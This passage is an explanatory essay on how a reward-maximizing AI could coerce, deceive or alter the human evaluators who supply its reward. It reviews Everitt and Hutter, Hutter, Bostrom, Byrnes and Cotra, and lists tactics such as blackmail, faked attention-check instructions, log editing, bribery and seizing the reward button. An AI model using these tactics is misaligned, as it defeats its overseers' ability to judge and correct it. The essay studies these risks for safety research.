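# The human evaluator as a manipulable part of an AI's reward channel

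## How an AI's reward passes through a human being

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes actions and receives a number called a reward, and a training procedure adjusts its behaviour so that it collects more reward. In many systems the reward depends on people, who either rate the agent's actions themselves or provide ratings from which a second program learns to score them. The agent's actions can affect these evaluators, so some AI safety researchers worry that a capable agent could collect more reward by threatening, deceiving or changing its evaluators than by doing what they want.

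Suppose a household robot's owner trains it with a remote control that has a thumbs-up button, which sends a reward of 1, and a thumbs-down button, which sends a reward of 0. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) analyses this arrangement because it is about the simplest way to put a person in charge of an agent's reward. Real robots have been trained in a similar way. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues taught a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, five behaviours through positive and negative feedback. The survey *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists several studies that collect feedback through buttons and similar controls.

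### From the kitchen floor to the number

Suppose the owner tells the robot to clean the kitchen and goes out. When she returns, the floor is clean, a pan is burnt, and there are still crumbs under the fridge. Researchers call the kitchen's condition, together with everything else that affects what happens next, the state of the world.

The owner rates only what she sees of the state from the kitchen door, which does not include the crumbs under the fridge. The robot has no access to her view. Everitt and Hutter treat both the owner's observation and her way of turning it into a rating as unknown to the agent. A programmed reward function is different, because designers can easily give the agent its code, and its inputs are the agent's own observations. In the TurtleBot experiments the ignorance was mutual, since the robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds from noisy image features that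 the trainer could not see.

The owner draws a conclusion from what she sees, and that conclusion may also depend on what she expects. MacGlashan and colleagues asked online workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. Participants rated each step on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise and treats). The researchers had scripted the dog to behave badly, passably or well in the first two runs, depending on the group, and to take the same passable route for everyone in the third. The first step of that route received an average of +9.8 from people who had watched a bad dog, −18.3 from those who had watched a passable one and −10.8 from those who had watched a good one. Three short runs with a cartoon dog are thin evidence about an owner who lives with a robot for years. Still, the same act earned praise or punishment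 depending on what the rater had come to expect, and the dog's earlier behaviour had helped to set that expectation.

Human trainers press the button about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they mean to rate. In that time, a robot working at the TurtleBot's pace makes roughly 6 to 24 more decisions, so the algorithm in that study credits each press to an action several steps earlier. A press can also differ from what the evaluator thinks. In Everitt and Hutter's version of the story, the remote works only with the owner's fingerprint and sends its signal through an encrypted channel. The robot gets around both protections by threatening to break one of her vinyl records whenever she gives less than the maximum, so she presses thumbs-up even when she knows the kitchen is filthy.

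Finally, the signal has to reach the agent, and something has to interpret it. In the experiment behind *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019), a sensor above a robot's head watched the teacher, and software converted nods into positive reward and head shakes into negative reward, by convention. The conversion is simpler with a remote, but either way the result is a number in a computer's memory, which the training procedure reads. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the theory of reinforcement learning places the mechanism that provides reward outside the agent's environment, while in practice the computer that stores the reward is a physical object that a capable enough agent might reach.

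Everything from the kitchen floor to that stored number makes up the reward channel.

### What the robot maximizes

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Formally it is a function π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s. The robot's policy might be to vacuum with probability 0.9 when the floor is dirty and the owner is out, and to wash dishes otherwise. Training searches for a policy that earns a high return, which is the total reward over an episode, the stretch of time that counts as one attempt. For the robot an episode could be a day. Researchers often discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the return is

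r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the day's third thumbs-up counts 0.81 times as much as the first. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return.

Some people who train robots by hand do not treat the button press as a quantity to maximize. MacGlashan and colleagues point to earlier work in which maximizing it produced "positive reward cycles". For instance, a robot praised for picking up a cup could earn more praise by putting it down and picking it up again. They instead interpret a press as feedback on how an action compares with the robot's current behavior, which also explains why praise tapers off once the robot has learned a good habit. The worry about manipulated evaluators applies most directly to agents that do maximize reward from button presses.

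That number is the observed reward, the reward the agent receives. The intended reward is what it would receive if the channel tracked what the designers want. Say the robot does ten chores in a day, and the owner presses thumbs-up nine times and thumbs-down once, for the burnt pan. In one of the nine chores she approved, the robot swept the dust under the rug, and she would have pressed thumbs-down if she had lifted it. Without discounting, the observed return is 9 and the intended return is 8, and the training procedure receives only the 9.

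*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) formalizes this distinction. The observed reward at time t is R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Sₜ is the state and Θₜ is the rule for giving reward then in force. The intended reward is R(Sₜ; Θ*), where Θ* is the rule the designers had in mind. Researchers call the rule in force the implemented reward function, and it can be a program, a trained model or a person. For this robot it is the owner, with her standards and mood that evening. The rug example shows that the two rewards can differ even when the right rule is in force, because the owner applied a good rule to an incomplete view.

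Pressing a button after every chore is tiresome, so designers often train a reward model, a program that predicts the rating a person would give. After a few hundred presses, a neural network might predict from video whether the owner would choose thumbs up or thumbs down, and then score the thousands of chores that nobody watches. Her judgement still sets the reward, but indirectly. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a related technique, in which the reward came from a model that estimates a robot's progress on a task. Success rates on four manipulation tasks rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 real-world attempts. The model learned to judge progress from recordings of people and robots at work rather than from ratings, although people still stepped in to guide the robots' exploration.

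An instrumental goal is something an agent seeks because it leads to more of what the agent optimizes. A cleaning robot gets no reward for having a full battery, but it can't clean with a flat one, so a policy that earns a high return will include trips to the charger. That goal is harmless. Researchers can draw a diagram of the reward channel to partly settle whether the owner's state of mind could become an instrumental goal in the same way.

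### Drawing the channel as a diagram

A causal influence diagram is a set of labelled points, or nodes, joined by arrows that show which things affect which. Square decision nodes stand for the agent's choices, round chance nodes for events and conditions in the world, and diamond-shaped utility nodes for what the agent optimizes, which here is the reward. For the robot, a chain of arrows runs from its action (a square) through the state of the kitchen, what the owner sees, her judgement and her button press (all circles) to the reward (a diamond). Arrows into a square instead show what information the agent has when it chooses.

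The designers intend this route. Everitt and Hutter add arrows for unintended routes, which lead straight from the robot's action to the owner's view, the owner herself and the reward signal. For example, if the thumbs-up button were on the robot's head, the robot could press it by banging its head against a wall.

In such a diagram, influencing something can be an instrumental goal only if that thing lies on a directed path, following the arrows forward, from one of the agent's actions to one of its rewards. The owner's bad day at the office may affect her ratings, but influencing it can't be an instrumental goal for the robot because nothing the robot does at home can change it. The robot's humming may keep a neighbour awake, but that can't be an instrumental goal either, because the neighbour has no button for rating the robot.

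Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) stated the rule precisely in *Agent Incentives* and proved it for diagrams with a single decision. To test whether an agent has an incentive to control a variable X, they imagine that X comes out as it would have under a different action, while every effect of the agent's action that doesn't go through X stays the same. The incentive exists if this changes the expected reward for every optimal policy. Suppose the robot cleans the kitchen but the owner's judgement comes out as if the kitchen were dirty, with everything else the robot did unchanged. She presses thumbs-down and the reward falls, so the robot has an incentive to control her judgement.

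The proof shows that if a diagram has no path from action to reward through X, no system that fits the diagram gives its agent an incentive to control X. If there is such a path, the proof shows only that some system that fits the diagram gives its agent this incentive, and the system under inspection may not be that one. The diagram alone can therefore rule out an instrumental goal but cannot establish one. For example, if an owner presses thumbs-up whatever happens, the owner's judgement lies on the path, but the robot gains nothing by influencing it because the reward is already at its maximum.

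The method also does not measure how strong an incentive is, and researchers who forget an arrow can wrongly conclude that an incentive is absent. An agent can affect something as a side effect without any incentive to do so, as the humming robot affects the neighbour. The method identifies what would benefit an ideally capable agent, but a particular trained robot's behaviour also depends on its training algorithm, its data and even the random numbers that started the training, as Everitt and Hutter acknowledge in their 2019 paper.

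That paper also adds a refinement for robots that ask questions. Suppose the robot asks the owner whether she wants the windows open, and her answer affects her ratings only through what the robot does next. Then the robot gains only from a more informative answer and has no use for a false one.

### Why the path has to run through the owner

When a program computes the reward, designers can at least try to separate the rule from the thing it scores. The robot should change the kitchen but not the code, so the designers can put the code on another machine that receives only images of the kitchen. In the diagram, they are trying to remove every arrow from the robot's actions to the rule except those that run through the kitchen. Everitt and Hutter doubt that this separation would hold forever, because a capable enough agent may find ways around most defences, but the designers know what kind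 of separation they would need to build.

It is hard to say where the wall would go in the owner's case. The robot is supposed to affect her judgement, because a rating that did not respond to its work would teach it nothing. Her judgement also can't be separated into a fixed rule and a changing input. The eyes and ears that tell her the kitchen is clean also take in flattery and threats, and what she learns through them can change the standards she applies next time. The virtual dog was not trying to manipulate anyone, yet its past behaviour helped to shift the standard by which people judged its next step.

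*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls a part of the world "delicate" when it is hard to say which condition of it deserves reward and when deliberate action on it can easily do harm. The paper's examples are people's preferences and political beliefs, and the owner's standards fit the description well. The obvious fix, rewarding the robot for leaving her with good standards, would require somebody to write down which standards a person ought to have. The paper is less pessimistic about accidental influence. It hypothesizes that most people keep thinking for themselves amid influences from many directions, so a robot with no incentive to influence the owner might do her little harm, but it treats proving this for any given case as an open problem.

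The owner could remove herself from the reward channel by training a reward model once and then no longer using the remote. Everitt and colleagues propose something similar for a system that recommends posts to a reader. They would reward it for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts, so that changing the reader's opinions earns it nothing, provided the model predicts what she would have clicked before the earlier posts had any effect on her. In the household, a model that learned from presses about kitchens will make mistakes about a nursery, and the robot may learn to exploit them. The standard remedy is for the owner to keep giving feedback that corrects the model, but then the robot's reward again depends on what she thinks.

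## Early arguments that a reward learner would manipulate its teacher

Marcus Hutter raised the worry about manipulated teachers in his work on an ideal agent called AIXI, about fifteen years before he and Everitt analysed the household robot.

### AIXI and its human teachers

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that collects as much reward as possible in a world about which it knows nothing at the start. In cycle k it takes an action aₖ, and its environment returns an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing these observations and rewards, and drops a program once it conflicts with what has happened. Each surviving program q gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits, so a program that is ten bits shorter counts 1,024 times as much. AIXI then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward up to the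 final cycle m. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the definition in one line:

aₖ := arg max_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ_{q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q))

Here U is a universal computer that runs program q on the agent's actions. Each "max" picks the best action for a cycle, and each Σ before the bracket averages over what the environment might send back. No computer can carry out the whole calculation, but an approximation has learned to play tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker without anyone telling it the rules.

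The formula contains rewards but nothing about their source. Suppose AIXI controlled the household robot. After enough experience, the programs with most of the weight would describe a world with an owner and predict how she reacts to a clean kitchen and to a threat. If they predicted more thumbs-up presses after the threat, AIXI would threaten her.

When Hutter introduced the model in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), he did not conclude that a reward learner would manipulate its teacher. He explains that people will eventually be the agent's environment, and that "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". He adds that under this one-way arrangement the agent can still become more intelligent than the people, and the people can still learn from the agent by treating part of its output as a reward to themselves. That comes close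 to describing an agent that trains its teacher, but he does not warn about it in the closing discussion.

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, dated January 2003 and published in 2007, Hutter discusses robots with bodies, "especially if they are rewarded by humans". He warns that a sufficiently intelligent agent could get more reward by psychologically manipulating its teachers or threatening them. His book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005) repeats the warning in almost the same words. He regards this as a general sociological problem that successful AI will cause, not a peculiarity of AIXI, because any intelligence superior to humans can manipulate them. The argument gives the agent a motive and an ability to manipulate, but Hutter does not compare the reward from manipulation with the reward from honest work.

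Hutter was less worried about an agent that hacks its reward signal directly. He thought AIXI might do this where there were no humans to manipulate, for instance where the reward served the agent's survival. But he expected it to resist because the long-term consequences would be catastrophic, which is also why most people avoid hard drugs. This argument does not apply to manipulating the teacher, because a robot can flatter its owner and still charge itself every night, whereas one that ignores its battery to press its own reward button will soon stop working.

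Hutter returns to the question in his 2012 survey, where he imagines a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain. Its reward combines its own condition, such as its battery level, with rewards and punishments from teachers. Hutter lists questions that researchers should settle before letting such a robot loose in society, and gives provisional answers to many of them. He answers that the robot will listen to a teacher and will probably copy itself if that serves its goals. He also thinks it will probably not take "drugs", but refers readers to Ring and Orseau's 2011 work on agents that can feed themselves false observations. He lists "Manipulate or threaten teacher to give more reward" without a "likely yes" or "likely no". Hutter thought many of the answers probably depend on the robot's upbringing, and he called much of the subject unexplored.

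### Hibbard's proposal to reward smiles

In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed using people's happiness as the reward for intelligent machines. Simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Designers would then build this recognizer into much more capable machines, which would receive positive reinforcement when it detected happiness and negative reinforcement when it detected unhappiness, without anyone having to press a button.

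Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, objected that a superintelligent machine with this reward might fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiling faces. The recognizer's training examples would show people smiling and frowning but no molecule-sized smiley faces, so training would not determine how it scores them. If it gave them high scores, a powerful machine would have a strong incentive to make them, since they take far fewer resources to produce than a happy person.

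Hibbard replied that any machine that capable would have a recognizer better than human judgement, which would not mistake a tiny picture for a person. Yudkowsky answered that the distinction looks trivial to people because they already care about it, and that a recognizer might draw its boundary elsewhere. The two were partly arguing about different things. Hibbard was right that better recognition would remove this example, but a machine can know what people mean by happiness and still be rewarded for something else.

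Even with a flawless recognizer, a machine could interfere with the people themselves. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this point in *Superintelligence* (2014), using the term "perverse instantiation" for cases where a machine achieves its goal in a way that defeats the purpose of whoever set it. A machine with the goal of making people smile might paralyse their facial muscles into permanent smiles, and one with the goal of making them happy might implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. The brain operation is harder to rule out than the smiley faces, because the recognizer is correct that the patient is smiling, and the patient may really feel pleasure.

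Hibbard came to treat this as a separate problem, which he calls corrupting the reward generator and equates with Bostrom's perverse instantiation in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The term also appears in the title of his paper *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*. He proposes judging outcomes at one time by the values that people hold at another, so that a patient's wishes after the operation would not count in favour of operating.

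The book also gives a reason to expect persuasion more often than surgery. Hibbard writes that advanced AI would defeat humans with "brains rather than brawn", and that its victims might not know what was causing their troubles. He imagines a company called Omniscience whose electronic companions talk to everyone and feed a central AI, which learns who influences whom and can predict how ideas and products spread. In 2015, engineers could largely understand a self-driving car's model of the world, so they could specify how the car should respond to a cyclist. Nobody could do the same for Omniscience's model of society, because no human mind could hold it. Omniscience's AI aims to maximize profits, but the same knowledge would help an AI whose reward depended on what people said about it.

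### Approval as evidence

As an alternative, Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) proposed a benevolent AI that would be uncertain about its own goals and would treat what its programmers say as evidence of what those goals are. A household robot built this way would want whatever the owner's thumbs-up is evidence of, such as a clean kitchen, not the thumbs-up itself. A thumbs-up obtained by threatening her records would give it no evidence about the kitchen.

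This works only as long as the agent correctly understands how the evidence arises. A robot that believed every press was accurate, even one made under threat, would again have a reason to threaten her. Yudkowsky's design therefore moves the difficulty from the reward to the agent's theory of what its programmers' words and ratings mean.

Hutter had said that intelligent agents *may* manipulate their teachers. Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) made a broader case against reward learners, arguing that agents like AIXI *will*, in general, find and modify the parts of their environment that generate their rewards. An online discussion, *A Monte-Carlo approximation of AIXI can play Pac-Man and other simple games*, summarizes his example that an agent dependent on human users for reward will try to replace them with a mechanism that gives rewards more reliably.

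A reward learner could go further than manipulating its teacher and replace him. *Universal agents and utility functions* imagines an AIXI agent that gets a reward whenever a man called Bob pushes a button. The agent values Bob only for pushing the button, and a motor would do that more reliably, because Bob sleeps, forgets and changes his mind. While the agent is too weak to install a motor, its best plan may still be to please Bob, so its behaviour gives its designers no sign of what it would do once it could. Dewey's word "will" depends on the agent being an ideal maximizer that knows enough about its surroundings to see the alternative, so it does not follow that every program trained with rewards would behave this way.

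Dewey proposed a different class of agents, which he called value learners. A value learner starts with many candidate utility functions, each of which assigns a number to every possible course of events. It gives each candidate a probability based on what it has observed, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility across all of them. As in Yudkowsky's design, Bob's button press could then make some candidates more probable without being what the agent maximizes. Dewey's design also faces a similar difficulty, because the agent's actions affect what it observes, and it may therefore be able to steer the evidence towards goals that are easy to satisfy.

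### Bostrom's reward tokens

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asked whether people could bargain with a reward seeker. He considered an AI that places final value on "cryptographic reward tokens", secret number sequences that its makers generate before building it. The makers store the tokens securely, hand them over at a steady rate while the AI cooperates, and destroy them if it tries to seize them. The AI can't produce the tokens itself, so it would gain nothing by tampering with its own reward signal.

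Bostrom also suggested making the AI impatient. The first token gives it 99% of the most utility it could ever have, the second gives it 99% of what remains, and so on. In his example, an AI that cooperates has less than a 1% chance of losing the next token, while one that rebels has at least a 2% chance. If losing that token ends the supply, the next token alone makes cooperation worth more than 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 of the utility still available. Rebellion is worth at most 0.98, even if the AI collects every later token, so the AI always cooperates.

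The margin is tiny, and Bostrom pointed out that human unreliability could erase it. The operator might change his mind, raise the standard, overlook good work or become incapacitated. If the AI estimated the combined risk of such failures at 3%, cooperation would be worth at most 0.97. Seizing the tokens at a risk of 2% would be worth at least 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.9702, so the AI would rebel. An operator who never means to cheat the AI can therefore give it a reason to take over just by being forgetful. Bostrom thought that for an AI that was never confined, hijacking a reward mechanism in human hands might be "like taking candy from a baby". He added that the scheme assumes people can tell whether the AI's results are in their interest.

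### Wiring an AI to a button on purpose

Bostrom's passage reappears in *Reward button alignment*, a 2025 essay by Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would learn the way he thinks the human brain does. Byrnes thinks the passage is dated in one respect, because researchers now rarely talk of "giving" an AI a final goal. They train it, and what it ends up wanting is hard to control. But he argues that it would be comparatively easy to make an AI want a person to press a particular button.

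Byrnes imagines an agent that plans with a model of the world and judges its plans with a value function, a learned estimate of how much reward a plan will bring. The designers connect the reward to a physical button on a wall and let the agent experience a few presses. Telling it about the button would not be enough, just as hearing about a drug doesn't make anyone an addict. The agent should already understand the world fairly well and should see each press, perhaps on video, so that its learning algorithm can connect the press with the reward that immediately follows. The designers should also turn off or weaken competing sources of reward, such as curiosity, and keep their promises about when they will press the button. Byrnes thinks a few presses would be enough, as a person who has eaten one delicious meal can work out how to book a table and find a bus back to the restaurant.

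Once the agent wants the button pressed, its owner can offer it deals. In Byrnes's example, the owner gives the agent $100,000 and promises to press the button if he can later withdraw $1 billion from the same account. He will wait a year after the withdrawal before pressing, so that lawyers and accountants can look for law-breaking and other problems have time to surface. He doesn't have to understand how the agent made the money. But the offer works only while the agent can't brainwash him, steal the button or kidnap his children, and Byrnes concedes that an agent able to make $1 billion on its own could probably do such things. For a weaker agent, Byrnes suggests a smaller job, such as writing a successful app.

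A more ambitious use would be to ask the agent how to align AI properly and press the button for a good answer. Byrnes sees two ways this could fail. The agent might produce a plan that convinces people but doesn't work, a serious danger in a field whose experts disagree about what a good plan looks like. Or it might find it easier to brainwash the judge or seize the button than to solve the problem. A debate could help with the first danger. One copy of the agent would propose a plan, another would attack it, and the more convincing copy would get its button pressed. But both copies would gain from controlling the buttons, so Byrnes expects them to cooperate to get control.

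Byrnes calls the scheme "a terrible plan" and wrote about it because he expects people to try something like it. If the agent escaped control, it might force people to press the button over and over, drug them so that they want to press it, or build a robot to do it. It might kill most or all humans to stop them from interfering, or breed them into a species of enthusiastic button pressers. Byrnes does not claim to know which it would do, because it is hard to predict how learned values will apply to situations unlike those in training.

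Hiding the reward button from the agent would avoid teaching it to want button presses. For example, people could pause the agent after it sends an email, score the email, and restart the agent with the reward already delivered. Byrnes still expects such an agent to try to get a copy of itself onto the internet, where it could gather power.

### Objections from Byrnes's readers

One of several objections in the comments on *Reward button alignment* is that the agent might stop wanting the button pressed as it became smarter. Drug addicts often wish they did not want the drug, or look for a better one, and an agent might likewise remove its own desire or come to pursue something only loosely related to the button. Byrnes answered that addicts have other drives that compete with the drug, whereas his recipe switches off competing drives. He also argued that an agent that tried other red buttons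 would get no reward and would soon learn which one mattered. His answer assumes that the agent keeps learning after deployment and that security measures stop it from rewiring its own reward. It is weaker against an agent that changes itself irreversibly before the lack of reward can correct it.

Another commenter thought the comparison with addiction too comforting, because addiction usually makes people less capable, which limits the damage they can do. If the designers' rewards also train the agent to be more capable, its craving and its abilities would grow together.

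One reader raised a different objection, that reward seeking might be better than the alternatives. An agent that wanted reward only within its current task might be less likely to scheme for a distant goal, and would have less to gain from a long effort to seize the reward process. The reader meant a different kind of reward seeker from the one Byrnes described, and offered the idea only for an intermediate stage of AI development.

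Readers also asked why hiding the button would not be enough. If people reward a robot for putting away rubbish before it learns of the button, it might come to care about tidiness and refuse a button press that could change its values. Byrnes agreed that an agent would not necessarily want the button, but claimed that designers could make it do so if they tried. He also doubted that hidden rewards would produce an honest agent. Since people can reward only what they notice, he expects such an agent to value *seeming* to finish the task and to avoid *getting caught* misbehaving.

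## The argument step by step: why coercing, deceiving or changing the evaluator can pay

Byrnes's readers disagreed with different parts of the argument, and such objections are easier to weigh against a numbered list of what it assumes about an agent whose reward comes from a person:

1. The agent optimizes the observed reward it will receive in the future.
2. Its actions can reach the evaluator before the evaluator settles that reward.
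3. It can predict how the evaluator will respond.
4. Some action open to it would raise the reward without the intended work.
5. That action has a higher expected return than honest work.

An agent that fits all five descriptions will coerce, deceive or change the evaluator, or do something else that has an even higher expected return, instead of doing honest work. The premise about expected return needs separate support, because a robot may know how to threaten its owner but still clean the kitchen if it expects the threat to fail.

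### A threat that gets past a secure remote

Everitt and Hutter designed "Dear vinyl records!", their case of a robot that holds its owner's records hostage, so that ordinary security could not help. Every rating is authentic. The fingerprint reader can confirm that the owner is pressing the button, but not that she is doing so freely. The robot also breaks records if anyone comes too close or if the power at its charging outlet drops, so she can't rescue the collection or cut off the robot's electricity without losing some records.

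Their Statement 9 generalizes this point to any agent that maximizes the discounted sum of its rewards, where each reward lies between 0 and 1. When a person supplies the reward directly, any history (the complete sequence of the agent's actions, observations and rewards) in which every reward equals 1 is optimal, whatever corruption produced those rewards. The proof takes one line because the sum depends only on the rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, no history can be worth more than 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. An agent reaches 10 if its owner presses thumbs-up after every chore, whether it gets that approval by keeping the kitchen spotless or by blackmail.

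In the formal version, this holds even if the evaluator starts out punishing corruption. An owner may have sworn never to reward a threat, but that makes no difference once the robot has drugged her into approving of everything. Everitt and Hutter similarly argue that if a programmed reward function punishes tampering, a sufficiently capable agent would replace it with a more generous one.

Statement 9 only makes the two lifetimes equal in reward. For the robot to prefer blackmail, honest work must also earn less than the maximum, and the threat must have a good enough chance of working. If its owner is already delighted every day, the robot has no reason to prefer blackmail.

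### Does the agent optimize future reward?

By definition, an ideal agent such as AIXI chooses actions to maximize its expected future reward, but a trained program may not. Training adjusts a program after its rewards arrive, so the program could simply repeat habits that earned reward in the past, such as wiping surfaces, without calculating future reward.

Ajeya Cotra argued in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) that training would push a capable model towards whatever strategy earns the most reward, whether or not the model values reward for its own sake. Some researchers had suggested to her that honesty might be an especially natural strategy for training to find. Cotra thinks it is dangerous to bet that a training method strong enough to produce a world-changing model will still settle on honesty where dishonesty reliably earns more reward.

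The *Appendices* to her essay on the blog Cold Takes describe what would change her mind. Researchers might show that a model can recognize the colour red, reward it for approaching red objects, correctly predict that it will approach purple ones instead, and repeat this with many other abilities. This demanding test puts the burden of proof on people who expect training to miss the reward-maximizing strategy. Experiments are needed to find out how closely real systems come to maximizing reward.

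It also matters that the premise is about future reward. A robot that cared only about the next button press would not give up a day's cleaning to seize records that would bring it more reward tomorrow. Cotra's model learns to maximize its total reward up to the end of an episode, so it can gain by giving up some reward now for more later in the episode. The premise might hold even after the rewards stop. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argue that a trained agent keeps acting to maximize the rewards it anticipates, even if it never receives any once it is in use.

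### Which training set-ups expose the evaluator

The robot's owner watches it work and presses the button afterwards, so anything it does before the press can affect her. Designers could object that they need not put a person in that position, but how far they can avoid it depends on how they train the agent.

Under live supervision, as in the records scenario, a person rates each action or finished task while training continues. This leaves the evaluator fully exposed to manipulation. Limiting the agent to text prevents hostage-taking but still allows persuasion, false reports and flattery, because the evaluator has to read the text before rating it.

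Designers can instead train the agent against a frozen reward model, which they no longer update. During that training there is nobody to threaten. Writing "give me full marks or I will delete your files" raises the reward only if the model happens to score threats highly. In Everitt and Hutter's diagram of an agent whose designers fix the reward function beforehand, no arrow runs from the agent's actions to the person.

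A frozen reward model still reproduces its raters' mistakes. If raters tended to prefer confident answers to correct ones, the model will tend to score confident answers above correct ones, and the agent can learn to bluff without a human present. The bluffing may then fool people who use the finished system, even though no one's reaction to it affected the agent's reward. If designers update the reward model with new ratings between rounds of training, human reactions affect the reward again, and an agent whose objective spans several rounds could gain by influencing the raters.

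Training a chat assistant on its customers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can expose the evaluator to more influence than training it on hired raters' judgments. A hired rater who compares two written answers reads only a few paragraphs that could influence them, whereas a customer may have talked with the assistant for an hour and may return the next day with opinions it helped to form. The company that runs the assistant can't simply forbid it to change its raters' minds, because people who ask for advice expect the advice to affect what they think.

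Everitt and Hutter's invented city of AItopia shows how much power such a system might have over its raters. An AI there manages water, electricity, traffic and public funding, and learns what citizens want from feedback they submit online. It discovers that it can submit feedback itself, and it approves all its own actions. Fixing that flaw would stop the fake feedback, but the AI would still control its raters' water supply.

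### How well can an AI predict people?

The robot may gain from manipulating its owner even though it does not know what she sees from the kitchen door or how she turns it into a rating, and even though people sometimes do the opposite of what anyone expects. It does not need to know her mind in detail, only that people generally dislike losing things they love, or that they tend to like compliments.

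Cotra expects a highly capable model to know a lot about the people who rate it. Its training data would contain a great deal of feedback, from which it could learn what raters look for, what they misunderstand and which biases they have. Designers would also have reason to teach the model about people, because an assistant that understands its users is more helpful. She compares the model to an English student who knows how a professor's politics affect essay grades, or a young lawyer who knows that drinking with colleagues after work affects who becomes a partner.

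She also considers whether a wide variety of raters would help, since their biases might cancel out. She thinks a capable model could infer from cues who was probably rating it and adjust, and that some tactics, such as flattery, work on nearly everyone. More variety might even make the model better at reading unfamiliar raters.

Persuasion experiments give some idea of what current systems can do. Hackenburg and colleagues, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), compared an AI with laypeople, elite competitive debaters and 19 professional canvassers from a British firm. The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They shifted people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and the AI shifted them by 5.9 points more (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 7.5).

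The researchers also tested whether persuasion led people to give money to charity. Compared with a control group, the AI's effect had a confidence interval of 16.6 to 26.0 points, while the canvassers' effect was 6.6 points. Participants then rated their conversation partner on 14 items covering seven mechanisms that might explain giving, including emotional activation, anticipated regret and information about what a donation achieves. The AI scored higher than the canvassers on all seven.

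These results are strong evidence that AI systems can work out what moves people, but they do not show that an AI could get a careful evaluator to reward bad work. The participants were hearing arguments about causes and charities, and one of the AI's methods was legitimate: sharing concrete facts about what donations accomplish. An evaluator checking a program or a scientific result can compare the AI's claims with something outside the conversation. The results apply most directly when the evaluator has little besides the conversation to go on.

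### Three ways to get a rating without the work

Everitt and Hutter give examples of each. The robot with the record collection coerces its owner. Another invented agent deceives its evaluator by hacking the person's Facebook feed and adding stories about how much better it has made the world. A simpler deception has already happened, when an agent that should have grasped an object placed its hand so that it only looked, to a human viewer, as if it were holding the object. Other invented agents change the evaluator. One develops a drug that makes people happy and likely to approve of anything, and gives its supervisor unlimited access. Another uses subtle cues to implant false memories of good deeds for which the AI has not yet been rewarded.

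The methods differ in what they cost, how easily people find out, and how long they go on paying.

| Method | Cost to the agent | Risk of discovery | How long the gain lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion | Needs something the evaluator values and a way to guard it | Certain, since a threat works only if the evaluator knows about it; the danger is resistance or outside help | Until the evaluator escapes, gets help or stops believing the threat |
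| Deception | Often less than the cost of the work | Grows as later evidence contradicts the story | One rating at a time, unless the agent keeps the story going |
| Changing the evaluator | High, because it takes close knowledge, long contact or something like a drug | Low from the evaluator, who no longer objects; higher from friends and colleagues | Possibly every later rating |

Deception is therefore the method a weak agent is most likely to be able to use. Each time the robot carries out its threat, there is also one fewer record left to threaten, and once the collection is gone the robot has nothing to bargain with.

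Cotra considers cruder options for a model in training. It might edit the logs of its own actions before evaluators read them, display a fake instruction telling raters to press thumbs-up as an "attention check", or bribe an employee with ideas that would earn a promotion. She thinks the model is less likely to try these than to quietly exploit people's biases, because employees would recognize them as serious violations and might respond with a large penalty or extensive retraining. But if the model tried one and it worked, training would immediately reinforce the behaviour, and a later penalty might not fully undo it.

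Cotra argues that a capable model could still gain from deception even if designers used better evaluators. Designers could let a model talk to people who believe the Earth is flat while better-informed people rate its honesty, so that telling the flat-earthers what they want to hear earns no reward. They could repeat this at several levels, with sixth-graders judging how the model treats third-graders, ninth-graders judging how it treats sixth-graders, and so on, hoping that it learns always to be honest. Cotra replies that a capable model would know that the series has to end somewhere. It could always behave as if the best available evaluators were watching and exploit only the errors they share. If the Catholic Church had trained a model in the 1400s, with its brightest scholars as judges, the model would still have earned more reward by keeping quiet about the Earth's motion round the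 Sun.

Designers could also require the model to justify its answers. Cotra expects this to work well in mathematics, where people can check a proof easily, and much less well in economics or policy, where intelligent people find bad arguments convincing.

Her replies weaken the case for improving evaluators' judgement as a remedy, but it still helps. Each error that evaluators learn to catch removes a shortcut, and where checking is easy, very few may remain. But better judgement does nothing against coercion, because the owner of the records already knows that the work is bad.

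### When the shortcut pays

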